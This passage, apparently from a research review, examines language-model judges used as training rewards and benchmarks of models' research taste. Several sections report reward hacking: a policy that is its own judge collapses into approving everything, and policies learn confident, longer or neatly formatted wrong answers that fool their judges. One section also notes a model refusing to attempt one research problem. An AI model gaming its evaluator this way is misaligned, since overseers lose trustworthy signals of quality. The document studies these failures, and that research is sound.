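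The checklists helped mainly by making the judge less likely to reject good work. The larger judge accepted 55% of the responses that met every requirement when it judged each response as a whole, and 86% of the satisfied items when it judged items one at a time. It accepted about 29% of failures in both cases. Some of its rejections of whole responses were reasonable, because it also considered whether the content was right, which the program ignores. Training with checklists beat training with overall verdicts by 3.4 points with the smaller judge but was 0.6 points worse with the larger one, so better judges may need checklists less.

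All this works only if a task can be broken into separate requirements. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work for more subjective tasks, and leave open-ended writing to future work. An essay can still be bad even if it has a clear thesis, three pieces of evidence and a reply to an objection.

### When the policy is its own judge

Dash and colleagues also tried using the same model as both policy and judge, with every update affecting both. The model could then increase its reward either by writing better responses or by approving more of them. Training did not favour better responses over more approvals, and by step 400 the IFEval score had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. They call this "always-yes collapse".

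They prevented it by also training the judge on checklist items with known labels, adding recent outputs that the judge had labelled with high confidence, taking several votes on each item, and penalising approval of items in responses that had failed overall. With all four measures, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. So self-judgment helped a little, but only when the judge was also trained on outside labels.

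DeepSeek took a similar approach in a much larger model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report for its V4 models, the company stopped using reward models that output only a number and instead uses rubrics and a generative verifier for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself is the verifier, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and write at the same time.

According to the report, this makes the scoring "highly robust" and requires only a small set of varied human annotations, because the model uses its own reasoning to generalise to complex tasks. This is the optimists' premise almost word for word. But the passage describing the design gives no supporting measurements, such as the judge's agreement with people or a comparison with a separate judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds that the use of rubrics in several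 production models, including Moonshot's and DeepSeek's, is often only partially documented.

The collapse Dash and colleagues saw need not occur in these larger systems. K2's critic ranks responses against each other, so it can't approve everything, although it could still come to favour whatever K2 tends to write. Moonshot's updates from verifiable tasks might limit this drift, as the labelled checklist items did. However, those labels were for the same kind of judgment that the judge had to make during training. A critic could keep ranking mathematics solutions correctly while getting worse at ranking stories, and the updates wouldn't reveal this.

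### Turning a story into a game

Wang, Shi and colleagues took a different approach, which was to change the task until it had a known answer. Their method is based on a party game in which players try to identify a spy. It is the main example of what they call reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR), and it works as follows:

1. Five copies of a model receive the same writing prompt, but one of them, the spy, gets a version with 20% of the text masked.
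2. Each copy writes a story.
3. Each copy reads all five stories and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote.
4. A copy earns a reward for a correct vote. In its role as a writer, it does better if its own story attracts fewer votes.

The game records who the spy is, so a program can check every vote. Suppose the spy's story gets three votes, one ordinary writer's story gets two, and the other three writers' stories get none. The four ordinary writers average 0.5 votes, 2.5 fewer than the spy. With both of the method's adjustable weights set to 1, the spy's reward is −2.5, and the ordinary writers share the 2.5 equally, at 0.625 each. Each ordinary writer then loses the difference if their votes are above the 0.5 average, or gains it if they are below. The writer with two votes ends up with 0.625 − 1.5 = −0.875 and the other three with 0.625 + 0.5 = 1.125 each, so all five rewards add up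 to zero.

Winning this game doesn't necessarily measure story quality, because only the votes can be verified. A writer's reward depends on how the other copies judged its story, and a note in the published algorithm describes these rewards as "non-verifiable". The method therefore still uses a language model as a judge, but the judge gets regular practice on a question that has a known answer and is about stories instead of mathematics.

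The practice question, which is to identify the writer who was missing information, is also not quite the same as judging quality. The two are close for summaries, since leaving out a fifth of a report makes a summary worse. The connection is looser for stories. An imaginative story that takes the prompt somewhere unexpected might look like the work of a writer who hadn't seen all of it, while a dull one that mentions every detail would not.

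In practice, the game seems to have worked better than this worry suggests. In 100 games for each task, GPT-4o gave lower ranks to stories and summaries that attracted more votes. More importantly, Wang, Shi and colleagues had ten PhD students rank anonymous responses to 400 writing prompts. The responses came from the trained model, the original Qwen3-4B, and two versions trained by earlier self-play methods. On the two sets of prompts, the students preferred the trained model to the original 80% and 85% of the time, and to the better of the two earlier methods 74% and 72% of the time. Its advantage over the original was also large for novelty (80% and 84.5%), which one might have expected the game to harm.

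This is the best evidence here that a model can improve at creative writing without human grades or a stronger judge. However, each prompt had only one reader, so the comparison doesn't show how far readers agreed, and the two earlier methods were weak baselines for writing because they rely heavily on verifiable answers. Only GPT-4o, not the students, compared the game-trained model with a policy trained using an ordinary judge, in this case GPT-4o with rubrics. The game-trained model won 48.9% and 48.2% of those comparisons, close to a tie. The grading may have slightly favored the other policy, since it had been trained on GPT-4o's judgments. The game also saved about $900 in judging costs.

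### What a model grader can miss

RLLM and Rubicon used language models to grade their writing gains and report no human comparison for them. This is weak evidence because the grader may share preferences with the judge that supplied the reward. Suppose readers like a policy's old and new responses equally, but training has given 40% of the new ones a confident tone that the grader always prefers. If the grader picks the new response half the time in the remaining comparisons, the new policy wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% overall, even though readers like its responses no better.

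Length is a known example of such a preference. AlpacaEval also has a win rate that corrects for response length. The policy that Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained on chatbot prompts gained 10.0 points on the ordinary win rate but only 6.4 on the corrected one, so over a third of the apparent improvement was associated with longer answers. This correction is possible because people know about the bias and can measure length. Nobody has a similar correction for a confident tone, or for preferences that they haven't noticed.

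Model graders can evidently tell good models from bad ones. *SPARD* (2026), which uses Arena-Hard to test a training method, cites a 98.6% correlation between the benchmark's win rates and rankings based on human preferences. In the spy game experiment, the students' verdicts were also close to those of GPT-4o, which had chosen the trained model over the original 81% and 75% of the time. But a high correlation across many models doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on a model trained against a similar judge, since that model may have learned what such judges reward.

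Graders may also be less competent at judging creativity than at judging other qualities. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compares models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. When asked which of two stories was more creative, every trained judge failed a basic competence check that both original models had passed. But training barely increased the judges' preference for predictable writing, even though it made the models' own writing more predictable.

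Human graders can also prefer long or confident answers, and ten PhD students may not represent the readers a developer cares about. But human graders didn't learn their preferences from the policy's training data, so their errors are more likely to differ from the judge's.

Moonshot or DeepSeek could test directly whether judging skill carries over, using a modest amount of human time. They would train two versions of a model that differ only in whether the critic receives updates from verifiable tasks, then run a blind comparison like the one with the PhD students. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. If people preferred the version whose critic received those updates 60% of the time, that would be fairly strong evidence that what the critic learned from mathematics and code helped it judge prose.

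## How well do models judge research ideas?

Besides finding mistakes, a judge of research proposals has to estimate whether a project would work and whether the result would be worth having. AI companies that want to automate research need this skill, because a system that can't tell good ideas from bad ones will waste most of its experiments. Several benchmarks from 2026 are meant to measure it, and their results look inconsistent at first. The best model on one barely beats chance, while the best model on another beats human experts.

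### Building TASTE

TASTE tests whether a model can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, which runs four-month projects. Claude Opus 4.6 read these proposals and inferred questions that might have motivated them, such as how to study attacks that get past the defences of a system that does well on existing tests. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own and settled on 45. Claude then wrote new proposals to address them, and the team kept three per question, or 135 in all.

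Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, and four of them read each set of three. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (about what a typical language model would write) to 5 (comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Since each set had two pairs of readers, Baig and colleagues could compare a researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

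The rise in agreement from 53% to 68% compares all judgments before discussion with only the strongly confident ones after it. Across all judgments, agreement fell from 53% to 49%. It rose only among strongly confident judgments, from 59% to 68%. These made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion, and in the rest, one researcher's preference didn't predict another's.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the label and let each proposal appear in at most ten pairs, since one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

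### What the labels can tell us

Each "correct" label in TASTE is therefore one confident researcher's opinion after talking to a colleague. Outside researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Most pairs contain proposals that answer different questions, and often no outsider had read both, so the estimate may compare one outsider's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where one outsider had scored both, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement.

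Disagreement between experts limits how well any judge can score. If each pair has a right answer and researchers make mistakes independently, as in the earlier calculation for proof graders, 77% agreement means that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then match about 87% of the labels. That figure would be higher if the researchers who supplied the labels were more reliable than the outsiders. With 53% agreement, a perfect judge would match only about 62% of the labels, which would be barely distinguishable from chance on a benchmark of this size.

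This calculation assumes that a right answer exists, which is only partly true. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model classify the causes of disagreement. About 32% of disagreements came from a researcher misreading the proposal, both researchers finding it confusing, or one of them not knowing about earlier work. More time would probably resolve many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and experiments could settle these. Experiments can't settle the 21% that came from researchers giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty.

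The labels also don't depend on what happens when someone carries out a proposal. Reviewers' scores for ideas only weakly predict their scores for the finished projects, so a model that disagrees with a label may sometimes be right. Finding out would be expensive, because the human-written proposals that Baig and colleagues started from allow up to $15,000 of computing a month for four months. At that scale, carrying out both proposals in one pair could cost $120,000 in computing alone.

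### Most models do no better than guessing

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. A model that guesses would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so only Fable 5 was distinguishable from chance, and only narrowly. Testing 19 models weakens even this evidence, because if all of them had guessed independently, there would have been roughly an even chance that at least one would reach 60%.

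Fable 5 became more accurate with longer reasoning, which is some further evidence that it was doing more than guessing. Between the lowest and highest effort settings, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it compared proposals and from 46% to 58% when it scored them one at a time. None of the other four models in this experiment (Claude Opus 4.8 and 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) improved in both formats. The optimists' premise that more computation makes a judge more accurate therefore held in both formats for one model in five.

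Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about 23% of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing would usually do.

The likely cause is that the models reward proposals for answering the question. Researchers and models were given the same rubric, which included an instruction not to focus on this. Yet on pairs that shared a question, 42% of the models' explanations suggested that the question had driven the choice, compared with 5% on other pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. This tendency could do more damage in training than on a fixed test, because a policy could earn reward by tying every paragraph back to the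 question.

Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models most sensitive to order tended to score worst, even though Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. Showing models examples of researchers' preferences helped some, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Opus 5. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples as a shortcut, for instance by noting which techniques a particular researcher liked.

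Newer models did not clearly do better than older ones. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the benchmark is too small to rank most of the models.

### Did anyone have enough time?

One objection to TASTE is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. The models typically used between a few hundred and a few thousand tokens, apparently without searching the web. Few people would commit to four months of work on this basis. More time would probably make the researchers agree more, since many of their disagreements came from misreading or unfamiliarity with earlier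 work. It is less clear that more time would help the models, most of which gained little from thinking longer.

The comparison also favours the researchers because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model worked alone. Without that discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

The way Baig and colleagues selected the proposals may also have made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals per question, and model graders helped discard most of them. The remaining proposals had therefore already passed screening by models, which could leave models with little basis for choosing between them. Models might do better at sorting proposals of mixed quality.

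### Spotting unsound designs

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used more varied material and asked the narrower question of whether a planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a major machine learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately from novelty and presentation. They removed papers with middling scores and papers whose reviewers disagreed, then had a model extract the research plan from each remaining paper without its results. The benchmark contains 1,099 plans, 641 with high soundness scores and 458 with low ones.

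On average, twelve models accepted 74.0% of the unsound plans. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong. The table shows the average and the results for three of the models. The last column is the share of sound plans accepted minus the share of unsound plans accepted.

| Model and instructions | Sound plans accepted | Unsound plans accepted | Difference |
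|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 0.18 |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 98.9% | 94.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 0.39 |

On average, strict instructions made the models reject more plans, both sound and unsound, without making them better at telling the two apart. With a difference of 0.18, a policy would learn about a fifth as fast as it would with a perfect judge, even if the errors were random. But Opus 4.6 sorted plans better under strict instructions, while GPT-5.4 rejected all of them, so a developer would have to tune the instructions for each model.

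Newer models show signs of progress, such as the rise from 0.04 for GPT-4o to 0.39 for GPT-5.4. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better still, but none of them is among the twelve tested. When Ho and colleagues tested an agent that could retrieve papers, it was still biased towards approval, which suggests that a lack of information is not the only cause of the bias.

The reviewers had read complete papers, so they may have marked some down for problems that only appeared in the results. To check this, 12 machine learning researchers judged 327 of the plans without seeing results. The models accepted 64.8% of the plans that these researchers considered unsound. That rate is still high, but only one expert read each plan, so it is unknown how often a second expert would have agreed.

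### Letting experiments decide

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses experimental outcomes, rather than opinions, as ground truth. The model under test works on an assigned problem in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. It describes an experiment to a second model, which writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model under test then decides what to try next. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming.

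At least two human experts attempted each of the eight problems under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing a model needed to match it. If the expert needed 40 hours on a graphics processor and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, though it refused to attempt one of the problems. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

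The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the models' final results, relative to the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved mostly by reaching a good result sooner.

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that are easy to verify and give quick feedback. A model that picks a poor experiment gets a bad score and can try something else, whereas a judge in TASTE gets no feedback. In Jaffe and Sherburn's setup, someone else has also already decided that the problem is worth solving.

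*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let the models choose the research questions. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. Before any experiment ran, they ranked each set of five and estimated the probability that each result would pass a threshold they had set. Other models then attempted all 415 experiments. Including the low-ranked ones is an unusual strength, because researchers rarely find out how the ideas they rejected would have turned out.

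The models were better at producing worthwhile ideas than at choosing among them. Model judges rated 194 of the 415 ideas as sound, valuable and new. A model's top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than the experiment the model had written first. The models' forecasts beat a base rate, but a fresh copy of the same model forecast about as well after seeing only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments, so reading the code and searching the literature had not measurably helped.

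Experimental results could show whether each forecast was right but not which experiment was most valuable, so three language models judged the experiments' value. Two of those models were also among the six being tested. If the models share a preference for certain kinds of experiment, that preference would be counted as good judgment.

Even a measured outcome needs interpretation. In one case, four sets of experiments tested the same claim, and all three reviewing models judged that every result supported it. Three sets passed their threshold of a 5-percentage-point difference, but the fourth failed because its threshold was 8 points. A judge that rewarded passing would have trained the model to set low thresholds.

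### Comparing models with later publications

Models' ideas can also be compared with published papers, which record what researchers chose to work on. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected over 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers that people in the same areas published in 2026. This tests which ideas models propose, not how well they judge other people's.

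Zhong and colleagues measured how closely the 2026 papers matched each other and used this as a human reference level. The models' proposals reached about 26% of that level on cited literature and 18% on ideas. The proposals matched human papers more often on the problem than on the approach. Models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than later models did, even though the later models might have seen some of the papers. But the test included small, fast models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so it is weak evidence about progress among the strongest models.

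A proposal that matches later papers could just be following fashion, and one that nobody pursued might have been an overlooked opportunity. Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals whose ideas no human paper shared received the worst reviews. This makes matching later papers a more credible measure of an idea's quality, although the experts could share their field's fashions.

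### Do the studies conflict?

| Study | What the model does | What counts as right | Main result | Are newer models better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Picks the better of two proposals | A confident researcher's preference | Best model 60%, other researchers 77% | No clear trend |
| SoundnessBench | Accepts or rejects a plan | Reviewers' soundness scores | Models accept 74% of unsound plans | Yes, in some model families |
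| TasteVal | Directs experiments on a set problem | Measured test scores | Best model has 2.3 times the expert's efficiency | Yes, rapidly |
| rTaste | Proposes, forecasts and ranks experiments | Results for forecasts, model auditors for value | Rankings no better than writing order | All models are recent |
| IdeaTaste | Proposes research | Papers published in 2026 | 18% of the human level on ideas | No |

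These results are compatible because the tasks demand different things. TasteVal gives the model a fixed goal and corrects its mistakes along the way. SoundnessBench tests judgments about flaws in a design, which are closer to errors in a proof than to questions of importance, and the better models score clearly above chance. TASTE and the rankings in rTaste test judgments about which idea is most worth pursuing, and models show little skill at this.

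Models may therefore be weakest at judging what is worth doing. But the evidence comes from the studies with the least certain labels, so some of the apparent weakness could reflect disagreement among researchers. Carrying out both proposals in a sample of TASTE pairs would help to distinguish model weakness from researcher disagreement. Agents could do this cheaply for small experiments, as in Kanke's study, though the results wouldn't settle how to weigh importance against tractability.

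### When a number can replace judgment

The contrast was especially sharp between two Anthropic studies from August 2026. Baig and colleagues found that models struggled to choose between safety proposals. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, AI agents tried to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

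Agents can succeed at research without recognising good ideas in advance if they can test ideas quickly and reliably. If one idea in ten works, an agent that tries twenty has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. When each attempt takes four months, the agent has to choose well before it starts, and a judge that is right 60% of the time doesn't help much.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that safety tasks with a numerical score are suitable for delegation even to AI systems that people don't fully trust, because anyone can check the result. But researchers still have to decide which scores are worth improving. Some questions are also hard to turn into a score at all, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

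## Does a verifier share the blind spots of the model it judges?

The inheritance objection is that a verifier will tend to miss what the policy misses. Researchers have tested it mainly on questions with known answers, where they can tell a shared mistake from a shared opinion.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure agreement beyond what accuracy would produce. Their score is (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *o* is how often two models agree and *e* is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong option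 about 1.3% of the time, so *e* is about 0.65. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, the score is 0.42. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.)

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend when they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer on 60% of these questions, compared with the third expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Sharing a developer raised that rate by only about two percentage points.

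Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed some of the same data with a statistical model that gives each answer option its own difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But the result depended on which models were in the data. When they included only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement almost vanished, and it returned as they added models from other developers. The statistical model estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same misconception, it attributes their shared error to the difficulty of the question.

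When a model and its verifier make the same mistake, the error goes undetected whatever its cause, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy. A more capable verifier should help if the question is just hard, while a misconception from shared training data may call for a verifier with different training.

### Do judges favour models like themselves?

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models, without giving the judges reference answers. Judges accepted more answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and acceptance was 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with under 32 billion parameters and 0.35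 to 0.45 for larger ones. This bias therefore seems weaker, but still present, in stronger judges.

Kim and colleagues tested a simpler kind of judge, using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. If the models' errors were independent, such a judge would score other models too low. On four-option questions, a judge with 80% accuracy would give a model with 60% accuracy a score of about 51%, because it would mark many right answers wrong. Instead, judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer. This can only happen if the models tend to fail on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer.

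In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared how well models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured how much accuracy rises when only the answers a verifier accepts are kept. For example, if a model is right half the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, three-quarters of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 25 percentage points.

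Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled those of the model they were checking. Training models to reason made them accept more of their own wrong answers, but it also made them better at checking other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from self-checking partly because they already check their work as they write. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

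This looks like strong evidence for inheritance, but part of it may reflect ability. When a strong model checks its own solutions, the solver is strong too, which leaves less room for improvement and probably makes the remaining errors subtler. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) found that subtlety alone can have a large effect. The study kept OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and varied the size of the Qwen model that solved grade-school problems. The verifier accepted 12% of wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% from one with 14 billion. Some of the larger model's answers may have been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, but these errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

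A stronger verifier helped considerably. On hard competition problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the right ones. Rejecting right answers matters in the systems Rajput and colleagues study, which send rejected answers to an expensive model. It matters less when the verifier supplies a reward.

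### Panels of judges

Taking a vote among several judges helps less when they tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If the average correlation between judges' errors is *φ*, then *k* judges are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent ones. Kohli measured a *φ* of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

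The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, but a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The panel did better than the average judge (67.5%) and about as well as the best single judge (71.8%). Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Mixing model families made little difference. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason in writing raised the average correlation to 0.456 and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy. This is some evidence against the idea that written reasoning will expose shared errors, though the task requires little reasoning.

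Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) raises a similar possibility. It tested whether three language models repeated 84 confident errors made by a cheaper kind of judge. The models repeated the errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would be expected. The judges might share a blind spot, or the human labels might contradict answers that the written criteria clearly support.

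Wrong labels don't explain all shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme values. Removing suspicious entries from the answer key changed little, and errors were not clearly more alike within model families than across them.

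The forecasting evidence that models share blind spots is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome of each question is the same for all three models, which can itself make their errors correlate. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

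Errors can be correlated even without shared training. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) studied fixed programs that check mathematics answers. Within a group of eight attempts at one problem, a program's errors had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Attempts at the same problem tend to have the same format, such as a fraction or a root, and a program that misreads one will often misread them all. Some of the correlation may also come from differences between problems.

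### A model trained on its own verdicts

The studies so far mostly use fixed outputs. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested what happens when a model trains on its own judgments. Qwen3-4B answered each grade-school math problem four times, then judged its answers without a reference. Zhou paired answers the model had accepted with ones it had rejected and trained it to make the accepted answers more probable. Zhou measured true accuracy with a hidden answer key that was not used in training.

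After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs. True accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

The acceptance rate depends on three quantities. If *a* is the policy's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers accepted and *f* the share of wrong answers accepted, then the acceptance rate is

*p* = *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Before training, *t* was 0.964 and *f* was 0.651, so *p* = 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. Right answers contribute about 0.20 of this and wrong answers about 0.51. Accuracy barely changed and the judge already accepted nearly all right answers, so almost all of the rise in *p* had to come from a rise in *f*.

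Subtracting accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

*p* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*f* − *a*(1 − *t*).

The gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*, because the second term can only reduce it and *f* cannot exceed 1. With an accuracy of 0.209, the limit is 0.791, and the gap reached 0.735. A developer can use the bound to find the largest possible gap, but not to predict whether the gap will get that large.

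About 0.51 of that gap existed before any training, so most of it came from a judge that was already bad at checking the model's answers. Training on the judge's verdicts added another 0.23. To confirm that the answers had changed and not just the judge, Zhou had the original model judge the new answers, and it accepted far more of the wrong ones. Those answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose by about 0.03 and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate.

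Zhou deliberately weakened the policy by turning off the model's reasoning mode and asking for only a final answer and a brief trace, which kept accuracy near 20%. With normal reasoning, initial accuracy was 76% to 88%, and the gap was only 0.086 to 0.125. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the model was right 89% of the time, the judge slightly underrated the model (a gap of −0.041).

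But a small gap doesn't always mean a good judge. In one test with normal reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. The gap was small mainly because the policy was wrong only about one time in six. A policy learning to write research proposals might fail much more often, and a judge that accepted half of those failures would approve far more bad proposals.

The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the judge's acceptance rate rose in only three of five runs.

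### Did the errors fool other judges?

Zhou had other models judge the same answers to test whether the policy had merely learned quirks of its own judge. If it had, the other models should have caught the errors. The table gives results from one of the three runs. Its last two columns show the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.

| Judge | Wrong accepted, before training | Wrong accepted, after | Difference, before | Difference, after |
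|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

All five judges got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the policy had trained only on its own verdicts. Llama looks most resistant in the second column, but it also accepted fewer right answers (65%, down from 75%).

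Both before and after training, the two larger Qwen models separated right from wrong better than Llama or Gemma did. These results don't support the idea that judges from the policy's own family are the worst choice. The judges differ in general ability, so this isn't a clean comparison of families, but a developer who chose Llama or Gemma for diversity would have got a worse judge than Qwen3-14B.

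Requiring judges from three model families to agree also helped very little. If the judges had erred independently, all three would have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%, of the wrong answers after training. Instead, all three accepted 55%, while Llama alone accepted 57%, so the other two judges caught almost nothing that Llama missed. The panel accepted a larger share of wrong answers in the other two runs, and the average across all three runs was 65%.

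The judges' errors already overlapped before training, when all of them accepted 44% of wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been 24%. Training then raised their individual error rates. As with the multiple-choice studies, the overlap doesn't prove that the judges learned the same misconceptions, because some wrong answers are harder to spot and any judges checking superficially would tend to miss the same ones.

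Zhou also used the three-judge panel as the training reward. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, also accepted more of them. Zhou argues that no voting rule can fix this if every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, because making an answer look more plausible then wins it more votes. If extra votes never count against an answer, the rule can't penalize this, and it can't reject an answer that every judge accepts.

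### Answering before judging

The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to answer the question itself. Zhou required it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only if the two matched. It then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, or about one wrong answer in a sample of 128 problems, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. When it was merely told to solve the problem independently and reject when uncertain, it still accepted 71.9%. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished worked about equally well on the full set of 1,319 problems, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

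If a judge solves the problem independently and accepts only matching answers, it must make the same mistake to accept a wrong one. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems when it could reason, so the limit was about 7%. A judge that accepts 71.9% of wrong answers can't be answering independently, regardless of its instructions.

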